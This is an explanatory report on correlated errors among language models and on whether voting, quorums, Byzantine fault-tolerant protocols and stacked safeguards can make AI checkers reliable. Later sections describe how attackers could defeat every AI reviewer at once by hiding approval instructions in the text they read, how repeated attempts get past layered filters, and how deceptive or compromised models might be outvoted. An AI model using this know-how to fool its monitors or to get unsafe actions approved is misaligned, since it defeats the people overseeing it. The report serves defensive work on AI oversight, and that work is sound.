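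It is not very surprising that models agree on wrong answers more often than chance would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Pairs agree more when both models come from the same company or are more accurate. On Helm, a shared company adds about two percentage points to a pair's agreement on wrong answers, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average adds about 13. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared company adds about seven points, a shared architecture eight, and higher accuracy five.

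Goel and colleagues found the same trend with 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the others in its group that came from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Answers were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of the errors that models appear to share. If the key marks a right answer as wrong, two good models will both give that answer and appear to share an error. Such cases make up a larger share of a model's apparent errors when it makes few real ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports such a check on 15 small models that made rough estimates of quantities. Removing the 5.5 per cent of questions with a suspect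 answer changed the models' average error per question by only about 5 per cent. But these were small models, and answer-key mistakes should matter most for the best ones.

Shared errors also affect models that grade other models. A grader tends to mark a wrong answer as right when it would make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that graders therefore overrate models less accurate than themselves. Goel and colleagues tested nine graders and found, after adjusting for accuracy, that all nine gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own.

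### Measurements on newer models

The models in those two studies, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, are several generations old. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 more recent models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a core group of 15, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.46 on a mix of easier benchmarks and 0.38 on a harder one. Within a model family, the averages were slightly higher, at 0.53 and 0.40. Recent models still share errors, but we can't tell from these figures whether they share more than older models did, because the questions and the measure are different.

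*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. The models included Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and much weaker ones. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. The paper gives no chance level for this figure, but with three wrong options it would be at least a third.

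A vote among all 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5 per cent. Manrique and colleagues attribute this gap to shared errors. Weak models also lowered the vote's accuracy, since individual accuracy averaged about 75 per cent and went as low as 57.7. But if 15 models with that average had failed independently, a majority would have been right about 98 per cent of the time, so shared errors must account for much of the shortfall. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, which makes it useful when the best model isn't known in advance.

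Models can share dangerous errors as well as harmless ones. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions, and a radiologist marked the wrong answers that could plausibly harm a patient. On each of the 15 most dangerous questions, more than half of the models gave a potentially harmful answer without reference material. On the worst question, 33 of the 34 did. Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts that adding voters makes the result worse on questions like these.

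Wind and colleagues also formed four groups of three models that voted on each answer. Without reference material, all three members chose the same wrong option on an average of 5.9 per cent of questions. The rate was 7.0 per cent for a group of Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-R1, which come from three developers. The groups did better than the average of the 34 models, but on average they were less accurate than their own best member and made more potentially harmful errors.

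A model's family does not reliably predict how it will fail. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, and the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies. The errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, 0.60. Family seems to matter more for models that answer questions about images. For 17 of these, *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them.

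### From correlation to an effective number of voters

Suppose n models are each wrong with probability p, and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ. The share of models that are wrong then varies from question to question, with variance

p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With independent errors the last factor is 1, so the variance shrinks towards zero as n grows. With correlated errors it never falls below p(1 − p)ρ, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) points out. We can then ask how many *independent* models would give the same variance. The answer is the effective number of voters:

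n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ.

| Correlation (ρ) | 3 models | 9 models | 15 models | 100 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 15 | 100 | none |
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Kohli's nine models had an average correlation of 0.39 when they judged how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other, so they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. Their majority was right on 72.0 per cent of 1,000 items, barely better than the best single model at 71.8 per cent. On three other sets of questions, the best model beat the majority by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. For Chen's core group of 15 newer models, the formula gives 2.0 effective voters on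 the easier questions and 2.4 on the harder ones.

The ambiguity of some items doesn't explain the result of Kohli's main test, which took the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer. On items where at least 80 per cent of the people agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent voters.

A test of forecasting gave a much higher correlation than Kohli's 0.39. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. If 15 models were correlated this strongly, they would be worth

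15 / (1 + 14 × 0.77) ≈ 1.3

independent forecasters.

However, the correlation of 0.77 is weaker evidence of shared mistakes than it seems, because every model's error includes the same outcome. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If two programs each picked a random number between 0 and 1 as their forecast, and half of the events happened, the outcome would have a variance of 0.25 and each forecast a variance of 0.083. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.083), or 0.75, even though their forecasts are unrelated.

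The formula still correctly implies that averaging such forecasts would remove little of the error. But Spiro's conclusion that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise" needs other support. All three overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which provides some of that support.

Asking the same model repeatedly reduces error less than the number of answers suggests. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, a model's repeated estimates scattered almost independently around its typical answer to each question. Averaging them removes the scatter but leaves any error in the typical answer. The errors in different models' typical answers had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods that give less weight to extreme cases. Combining models reduced these errors by a factor of only 1.0 to 1.65, compared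 with the 2.8 to 3.9 expected if the errors were independent.

### What the effective number leaves out

The effective number of voters doesn't determine how often more than f models will be wrong at once. It depends only on the correlation between the errors of *pairs* of models, and groups of models with the same pairwise correlation can have very different chances of a larger joint failure.

If three models are each wrong on 10 per cent of questions, and any two are both wrong on 4 per cent, the correlation between two models' errors is one third, which gives 1.8 effective voters. Both rows of the table match these figures.

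| | Exactly one wrong | Exactly two wrong | All three wrong | At least two wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 6% | 12% | 0% | 12% |
| Case 2 | 18% | 0% | 4% | 4% |

The effective number is 1.8 in both cases. If two matching votes are enough and the wrong answers match, the vote fails on 12 per cent of questions in case 1, which is worse than using a single model, and on 4 per cent in case 2. If all three votes must match, case 1 never produces a wrong decision, but case 2 still does on 4 per cent of questions.

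Chen proves that for three or more models, pairwise correlations can't determine how often all of them fail. In his data, all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent, so no vote among them could be right on those problems. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlation of every pair underestimated this rate, predicting 2.3 per cent. The observed rate is uncertain because it rests on only 17 cases, but the lower end of its 95 per cent confidence interval, 3.0 per cent, is still above the prediction.

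Kohli's panel shows a similar excess of shared errors. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous answers were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, so unanimity was much weaker evidence than it appeared.

The Colombian data bear most directly on a fault bound. Fifteen nodes can tolerate at most four Byzantine faults, but at least 12 of the 15 models were wrong on 27 of the 305 questions, or about one in 11. If the models' errors were independent and their average accuracy were the same, this would happen on fewer than one question in 50,000.

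Flawed questions caused some of these joint failures. Among the ten hardest questions, Manrique and colleagues found two that referred to a document the models hadn't received and one with a contradictory answer option. Such cases exaggerate how many misconceptions the models share. They still matter for a working system, where a missing document would also affect every model.

### When mixing models helps

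A second model can correct some of the first model's errors, but it can also spoil some of its right answers. Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, works out the balance. Let p be the accuracy of the stronger model and q that of the weaker one. The share of questions that only the weaker model gets right is

r = q(1 − p)(1 − φ),

where φ is the correlation between the models' results, divided by the highest correlation that their accuracies allow. The share that only the stronger model gets right is r + (p − q).

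Suppose two models are 90 and 80 per cent accurate and φ, the correlation between their errors, is 0.5. Only the weaker model would be right on 4 per cent of the questions, and only the stronger on 14 per cent. Leaving aside questions where both are right or both are wrong, combining them beats the stronger model alone only if the share of the first group the combination gets right is more than 3.5 times the share of the second group it gets wrong. If both models were 90 per cent accurate, each group would be 4.5 per cent of the questions, and any tendency to favour the right answer would help.

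Ali tested this on ten open models, using graduate-level science questions and a set of digital forensics tasks in which the models used tools. The adjusted correlation φ explained 67 per cent of the variation in gains on the main set of science questions, while the ordinary correlation explained at most 9 per cent on any of the three sets. Someone choosing a second model should therefore look for one that is about as good as the first and fails on different questions.

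Chen likewise finds that, at equal quality, combining answers from models with less similar errors works better than combining repeated answers from a single model. On the harder benchmark, the best of his 15 models was right on 85 per cent of questions, but at least one of the 15 was right on 97 per cent. It is hard to tell which model to believe on a given question, however. Four automatic methods for choosing one, tested on the easier benchmarks, captured at most 9 per cent of the possible gain there.

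Voting works better on questions with many possible wrong answers. If six of 15 models give the right answer and the other nine split among five wrong ones, with at most two votes for each, the right answer wins with only six votes. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) makes this point about open-ended reasoning, where voting can succeed even though the models' failures are strongly correlated. But the rule must let the most common answer win without a majority, or the group in this example would reach no decision.

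Whether models come from different families may matter less than how they were trained or what role they play. *LLMBoost* (2025) combines two Llama models, one much smaller than the other. Together they scored 83.7 on common-sense tests, versus 80.0 for the larger model alone, but gained only 0.9 points on arithmetic.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that using a checker from another model family did not reduce the errors it shared with the original judge. Replacing some of the judge's verdicts with those of another set-up raised accuracy most, by 10.0 percentage points, when the two set-ups' errors were least alike, and least, by 3.0 points, when their errors were most alike. However, a smaller model working alone was as accurate as the best of these combinations.

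Differences between models can also help in training. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on the answers of weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The stronger model improved more when its errors were less like the weaker model's, though adjusting for the accuracy gap between the two models greatly reduced this relationship.

Giving models better information can reduce their joint errors more than changing the models. In the radiology study, when the group of Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models had no reference material, they all chose the same wrong option on 7.0 per cent of questions. This fell to 2.0 per cent when they had a clinician's explanation that supported the right answer, plus one distracting sentence. The clinician knew the answer when writing the explanation, so a real service couldn't be expected to do as well.

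When an automatic search supplied passages from a radiology website instead, the rate rose to 9.0 per cent, although average accuracy across the 34 models improved slightly. Every model received the same passages, so a misleading passage could affect all three. Wind and colleagues did not test whether it would help to give each model different sources, the equivalent of putting the bank's machines in separate buildings.

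## Can a quorum of AI models make an action safe?

A quorum can ensure that a system acts on one agreed answer, but not that the answer is right. If enough models approve a harmful action, the protocol carries it out as designed. Voting protects against harm only to the extent that something besides the vote, such as measured error rates or an outside check, limits how many models can be wrong at the same time.

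*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) is the most direct proposal for using Byzantine protocols this way. For critical decisions, it would replace a single AI model with 3f + 1 models (four if f is 1), preferably with different designs, training data and suppliers. The models all receive the same input and use PBFT or a similar protocol to agree on each output before the system acts on it. A supervisor flags any model that the others outvote too often, and restarts or replaces it.

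This would stop any one of the four models from acting alone, even if an attacker took it over or it turned out to be deceptive. But deVadoss and Artzt describe a design and do not report building or testing it, and one of their own examples shows its main weakness.

In the example, a self-driving car has five decision modules. Four classify an object on the road as a harmless plastic bag and vote to continue. The fifth classifies it as a person and votes to brake. The car follows the majority and drives on.

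If the fifth module is right, the car hits a person even though every message arrived, every module voted once and the decision had a proper quorum of four out of five. Four modules were faulty in a system that tolerates only one, so the guarantee no longer held, but nothing in the car could detect this. The supervisor then makes matters worse by counting the disagreement against the only module that detected the person and, if this happens often enough, replacing that module.

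A vote of three to two would give neither side a quorum of four. The bank's service can stop and wait, but a car keeps moving while it waits for a decision, so its designer has to choose what the car does when the modules can't agree.

deVadoss and Artzt also cite the Space Shuttle, where four computers ran the same software and a fifth ran independently written software. The fifth was a backup, and this matters. If it had simply been a fifth voter, it would have lost four to one whenever the shared software was wrong, which is the case it was there for.

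They acknowledge that models with a shared bias or a flawed objective could consistently agree on a bad decision, and they recommend voting only alongside other safeguards. This is a large concession because current models often make the same mistakes.

### What the bank has and the car lacks

The bank's machines have a specification that determines which answers are faulty. If the program turns a given sequence of requests into a balance of 165 euros, a machine that reports 160 is faulty. Vision models can disagree about a blurry shape, or all be wrong about it, without any of them malfunctioning. deVadoss and Artzt suggest treating a model's deviation from the others as a Byzantine fault, which in effect defines the majority as correct.

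*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) instead treats wrong answers as crash faults, so that 2f + 1 models are enough. The category fits poorly, since a crashed node sends nothing and a wrong answer counts as a vote. A better argument for 2f + 1 is that if one trusted program collects and counts all the answers, equivocation and unreliable networks are minor worries, and a simple majority of correct answers is enough, as it was for the flight computer's rudder. Neither number protects against more than f wrong models.

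The bank's machines also produce outputs that a program can compare. deVadoss and Artzt mention a quick version of their scheme in which models exchange hashes of their outputs and accept the output if all the hashes match. Two language models rarely word an answer identically, so the hashes would usually differ even when the models agree. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves a theorem about majority votes, but the theorem applies rigorously only to discrete outputs that can be compared unambiguously, such as "brake" or "continue", and not to a page of medical advice.

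Votes can be miscounted even when the models' outputs are short and technical. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) describes two models that grant the same access to a storage folder but write the fields in a different order. If the system compares the raw text, it counts their votes as being for different rules. Converting both rules to a standard form solves this, but the system may then add up approvals of different permissions. This can happen if one model thinks a wildcard in the rule covers subfolders and another thinks it doesn't.

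Some designs avoid comparing answers directly. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025), some models write answers and others score them. The system combines the scores using their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, which a minority of false scores can't move very far. Most of the scorers must be honest, and they must also be competent, because honest mistakes in scoring can make the median wrong too.

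Another idea, which deVadoss and Artzt suggest for future work, is to give confident models more weight. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) criticizes an earlier system of this kind for implicitly trusting Byzantine models to report their confidence honestly. In the paper's own method, the receiving model judges how much confidence an answer deserves.

The most serious difference is that a single input can mislead every model. The bank's machines won't all add a confusing deposit wrongly unless they share a bug. In one test in *STRIVE* (2026), a study of how well models judge plausibility, all 11 AI judge set-ups disagreed with the human verdict on five of 30 items, so no voting rule could recover the human verdict on those five.

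Asking one model many times has the same limit. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had a model check programming work against a list of criteria, nine times for each criterion. On about a fifth of the criteria the model was wrong more often than right. There, a single vote was correct 10.5 per cent of the time, a majority of five votes 4.4 per cent, and a majority of nine never. (The last figure had to be zero, because the paper sorted the criteria by the results of the same nine runs.)

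Finally, the proofs assume that non-faulty nodes follow the protocol, and language models may not do so. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), groups of 4, 8 and 16 small models exchanged messages and tried to agree on a number, with no preference about which. Larger groups succeeded less often even when no agent was Byzantine, and a single Byzantine agent made the success rate collapse. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) also found that prompted models can fail to agree even when the number of faulty agents is well within the one-third limit. A simple remedy is to let ordinary software run the protocol and ask the models only for their votes. The software can then guarantee that the votes are counted properly, but not that they are right.

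### An honest quorum for an invalid action

He and Yu start with a case in which the protocol works perfectly. An operator asks to give a software account write access to a company's live systems, which it could previously only read. Several AI models review the request. Each identifies itself correctly, examines the same evidence, votes once and answers in time. A quorum approves the change, which breaks a rule meant to keep two parts of the system separate.

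They call this the honest quorum problem, where "honest" means only that the models followed the protocol. If a model follows the protocol but misjudges the request, they call that an epistemic fault.

Their first results show that a vote count alone cannot prove an action is valid. If a valid request and an invalid one produce exactly the same set of signed approvals, a rule that looks only at the approvals must treat them the same way. Such a rule can therefore accept an invalid action if it ever accepts anything. To rule this out, the system needs a program that can check validity, a trusted verifier, independent evidence, or a justified limit on how many models will wrongly approve the same action.

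He and Yu develop the last option. Besides f, the number of Byzantine models, they introduce two bounds:

- e is the largest number of other models that will wrongly approve the same invalid action.
- u is the largest number of other models whose support for a valid action will be unusable, because they reject it, abstain, answer too late or give an answer that doesn't match.

Each bound may fail with some small probability that the operator chooses. With n models and a quorum of q, there are three conditions:

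1. q > f + e, so that an invalid action can't get enough approvals.
2. 2q − n > f, so that two conflicting actions can't both get a quorum.
3. q ≤ n − f − u, so that a valid action can get enough approvals even if the Byzantine models stay silent.

The second condition is the usual one for consistency. It doesn't contain e, because a model that is merely mistaken still votes only once and so can't support two conflicting actions. Combining the first and third conditions gives n > 2f + e + u, and combining the second and third gives n > 3f + 2u. If e and u are both zero, the two bounds reduce to the familiar n > 3f.

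Together, the first and third conditions mean that the least popular valid action must get more votes than the most popular invalid one. If it doesn't, no threshold can separate them.

He and Yu give an example with seven models, one of them Byzantine. For seven copies of the same model, they assume e = 5 and u = 2. The quorum must then be more than six but at most four, which is impossible. For a mixture from three model families, they assume e = 2 and u = 1, so the quorum must be exactly five. If they had counted every mistaken model as Byzantine, they would have needed ten models, since 3 × (1 + 2) + 1 = 10.

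The conditions are proved, but the numbers in the example are invented, and nobody knows whether a real mixture of models would do as well. The exam on Colombian law gives some reason for doubt, because on 9 per cent of the questions at least 12 of the 15 models were wrong. If wrong answers there behaved like approvals of one invalid action, e would have to be at least 12 for the bound to hold 95 per cent of the time. With one Byzantine model, the quorum would then have to be at least 14 out of 15, and all 14 other models would have to approve every valid action. Exam answers are only a rough substitute for approvals, but models this strongly correlated would leave almost no room for a workable threshold.

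The meaning of e also depends on which actions it covers. He and Yu formally define e for a whole workload by its worst invalid action, so one invalid action that every model wrongly approves raises e to the maximum. But they estimate e by counting how often the wrong approvals exceed a given number across a sample of tasks. With their error rate of 5 per cent, the bound could fail on one invalid action in 20. That might be tolerable for accidental mistakes, but He and Yu warn that an attacker who chooses which request to submit can steer the system towards rare cases where the average doesn't apply.

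### How many causes would it take?

Counting models can also hide how few things have to go wrong. In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu instead measure the smallest number of faults that together reach enough reviewers to approve an action. They list the faults that could mislead reviewers, such as a stale data feed or a corrupted document, and record which reviewers each fault can reach. They also list a separate fault for each reviewer's own mistakes.

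Suppose five models, A to E, review changes to a computer network, and three must approve each change. If A, B and C all read the same outdated monitoring data, that one fault can get an unsafe change approved. If the rule required four approvals, it would take two faults, the outdated data and another that affects D or E. It would also take two if three approvals were enough but only A and B read the outdated data. If no fault could affect more than one reviewer, it would take three. In general, if m approvals are needed and no fault affects more than r reviewers, it takes at least m/r faults, rounded up, to get an unsafe change approved.

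The count depends on how far back someone has traced the data. If two reviewers must both approve and they use different interfaces, they seem to have separate sources, so the count is two. If both interfaces draw on the same database, the count falls to one. He and Yu prove that finding more shared causes cannot raise the count, so a high count may mean that nobody has traced the data far enough.

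They also prove that an unsafe approval requires at least as many faults as the count, provided that every wrong approval results from a fault on the list and that the record of which reviewers each fault can affect is complete. These conditions are hard to meet for language models, because nobody can list every misconception that two models picked up from the same training data. The count also doesn't measure how likely the faults are. A system that depends on two data feeds that each fail every week has a higher count than one that depends on a single very reliable feed, but may well be more dangerous.

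He and Yu simulated panels of three reviewers in which two approvals were enough to pass an action and one data source was false. When three different models all used the false source, they approved 96.8 per cent of unsafe actions. Three copies of the same model with separate sources approved only 6.7 per cent. But the reviewers were random draws with failure probabilities that He and Yu had set, and the paper acknowledges that the comparison left out any fault the three copies might share. The results therefore don't establish that separate data matters more than different models.

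A set of 120 tasks for testing the idea on real models has been prepared but not yet run. In one, an agent proposes to delete a copy of a database. The first source falsely reports that nobody is using it, while two others correctly show active connections. A real model might find the first report suspicious, which would make shared data less harmful than in the simulation. It might also approve the deletion despite correct data, which would make separate sources less useful.

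### Majority, supermajority or veto

The decision rule determines which kind of mistake the system makes more often. Suppose five checkers review every action, and each approves 10 per cent of harmful actions and objects to 5 per cent of harmless ones. The table compares independent errors with a case in which 2 per cent of harmful actions deceive all five checkers, while each checker still approves 10 per cent of harmful actions overall.

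| Rule | Harmful actions that pass, independent errors | Harmful actions that pass, 2% deceive everyone | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker alone | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Majority (3 of 5 approve) | 0.86% | 2.5% | 0.12% |
| Supermajority (4 of 5 approve) | 0.05% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Unanimity, or a single veto | 0.001% | 2.0% | 23% |

With independent errors, each stricter rule greatly reduces the harm that gets through. With shared errors, the benefit almost disappears after the first step, but the stricter rules stop as many harmless actions as they do with independent errors. Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful. With shared errors, moving from a supermajority to unanimity would prevent about one harmful action in every five million actions and stop about a million harmless ones.

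Needless stops can also cause harm. If a person has to review everything the checkers stop, a large number of harmless cases encourages careless approvals. He and Yu mention this problem in their work on infrastructure agents.

A veto is most useful when one checker can detect something the others can't. In thick fog, a car's radar may be the only sensor that detects a pedestrian, and a majority vote of five modules will then always miss the person. deVadoss and Artzt recognise this and suggest requiring unanimity for extremely sensitive actions and a majority for routine ones. But requiring unanimity to keep driving would also make the car brake for a plastic bag whenever any one module misclassified it as a person. Unanimity also lets a single Byzantine checker block every action, since a quorum of all n models satisfies the third of He and Yu's conditions only if f and u are both zero.

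The safety of a four-out-of-five rule also depends on which action needs the votes. If four of five modules must agree before the car may continue, two objections stop it. If four must agree before it brakes, two modules that miss the pedestrian are enough to keep it moving.

Several experiments have tried rules between a majority and a veto. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) used 14 models to judge whether other models' outputs were valid. The judges approved invalid outputs too often, so a simple majority had an error of up to 14.8 per cent across the six models tested, not much better than the worst single judge's 17.6 per cent. Rejecting an output whenever at least four of the 14 objected cut the largest error to 2.8 per cent. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) tried four ways of combining three judges of legal answers. The best method applied a red label if any judge gave one and otherwise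 followed the majority.

When every checker answers, rejecting an action if at least four of 14 object is the same as requiring 11 approvals, and giving each checker a veto is the same as requiring unanimity. When a checker fails to answer, the missing vote counts as an objection if the rule counts approvals, but as consent if it counts objections. *Beyond Consensus* got better results by counting objections, because many votes were missing and few outputs were invalid. Counting approvals is safer for dangerous actions, because under a veto rule an attacker can get an action approved by crashing or delaying the one checker that would have objected.

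*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) reports the fullest test of a combined rule. Its prototype uses two to seven models, depending on the risk, to review changes to cloud systems. It weights each approval by the model's past reliability and gives some specialist roles, such as a security auditor, a veto if they are confident enough. On test cases it approved 0.3 per cent of the unsafe changes, compared with 18.5 per cent for a single model that checked its own proposal. The veto seems worthwhile, because removing it raised unsafe approvals to 3.7 per cent and only reduced wrong rejections of safe changes from 3.1 to 2.6 per cent.

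The 0.3 per cent figure is uncertain because it comes from only 120 unsafe scenarios, each run five times, which He and Yu generated from templates and labelled themselves. Even if none of 120 independent scenarios had led to an unsafe approval, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the true rate would be 2.5 per cent. The rate also depends on how correlated the models' errors are. When He and Yu resampled the votes at different levels of correlation, the rate of unsafe approvals rose from 0.1 per cent with no correlation to 8.4 per cent with full correlation.

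Weighting votes more cleverly is unlikely to make up for shared errors. Kohli tried two established weighting methods on his nine judges. Even with access to the correct answers, the methods closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved.

### When several layers all have to fail

Many AI systems use several safeguards in sequence. A request for help with a crime might have to get past a filter that reads requests, the model's own training to refuse, and a filter that reads answers. Harm occurs only if all three fail, so this is the same as requiring unanimity to act.

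If each layer fails on 10 per cent of harmful requests, it is tempting to multiply the rates and conclude that one in a thousand gets through. The correct formula is

P(all fail) = P(1 fails) × P(2 fails | 1 failed) × P(3 fails | 1 and 2 failed).

Requests that reach the later layers have already got past the earlier ones, so they are probably better disguised. Suppose the second layer fails on half of the harmful requests that got past the first, and the third on 80 per cent of those that got past both. Then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4 per cent of harmful requests succeed, 40 times the first estimate. This can happen even if each layer fails on only 10 per cent of all harmful requests.

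Given only the three individual rates, the combined rate could be anything from zero to 10 per cent. It is zero if no request defeats all three layers, and 10 per cent if the same requests defeat every layer. Multiplying the rates can even overestimate the combined rate if the layers complement each other, as different programming methods can. A filter that looks for suspicious wording and a rule that blocks large payments might be such a pair.

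A weakness shared by every layer sets a minimum failure rate, as in the beta-factor model. If 1 per cent of harmful requests use a language that all three layers handle badly, and so get past all of them, at least 1 per cent will succeed however many layers of the same kind the company adds. He and Yu prove in *The Honest Quorum Problem* that votes among models have the same kind of minimum.

Attackers look for such weaknesses. Every AI checker has to read the proposed action and the evidence for it, so an attacker can reach all of them at once by hiding instructions to approve in that text. An attacker may also try repeatedly. Even if the layers are independent and each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, a thousand independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learns from each failure should do better.

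The best way to estimate the failure rate of the whole stack is to run it against one set of attacks and count those that pass every layer. Showing that at most one attack in a thousand succeeds would take about 3,000 representative attacks without a success, while showing that at most 10 per cent get past a single layer would take about 30. As with separately written programs, testing each layer and multiplying the failure rates takes fewer tests only because it assumes that the layers fail independently.

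### Putting the assumption in writing

Proposals for AI checkers state this assumption in different ways. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) makes it a premise of a theorem. One AI judge screens an answer, and a majority of K further votes must then accept it. The chance of accepting a false answer shrinks as K grows if the votes are independent and the judge wrongly accepts a false answer less than half the time. In practice the same judge can cast all K votes, but then extra votes don't help with answers the judge usually gets wrong.

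deVadoss and Artzt state independence as a condition and then offer advice on meeting it. They say that the guarantee is void if one design flaw affects more than f modules, and recommend different architectures, training data and suppliers, but give no way to tell how much diversity is enough.

He and Yu want operators to measure the shared errors and record the result. Their "risk profile" would form part of a system's safety case, the written argument that the system is safe enough to use. It would state:

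- the kinds of task it covers, and the models and quorum it applies to
- upper estimates of e and u, with confidence intervals
- the versions and origins of the models, prompts, data and tools
- how far the models' sources of evidence may overlap
- an expiry date, typically after 30 days

A change to any model, data collection or tool would invalidate the profile. The system would then use a stricter threshold or refer decisions to a person until the operator had repeated the measurements.

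This is more useful than a claim that the checkers are independent, because an auditor can compare it with what the operator runs. It still can't show everything the models have in common, because companies that use commercial models usually can't inspect how those models were trained, and a supplier may change one without notice. He and Yu therefore recommend allowing a margin for correlated errors that the tests didn't find. They don't say how large the margin should be, and the tests can't be used to determine it.
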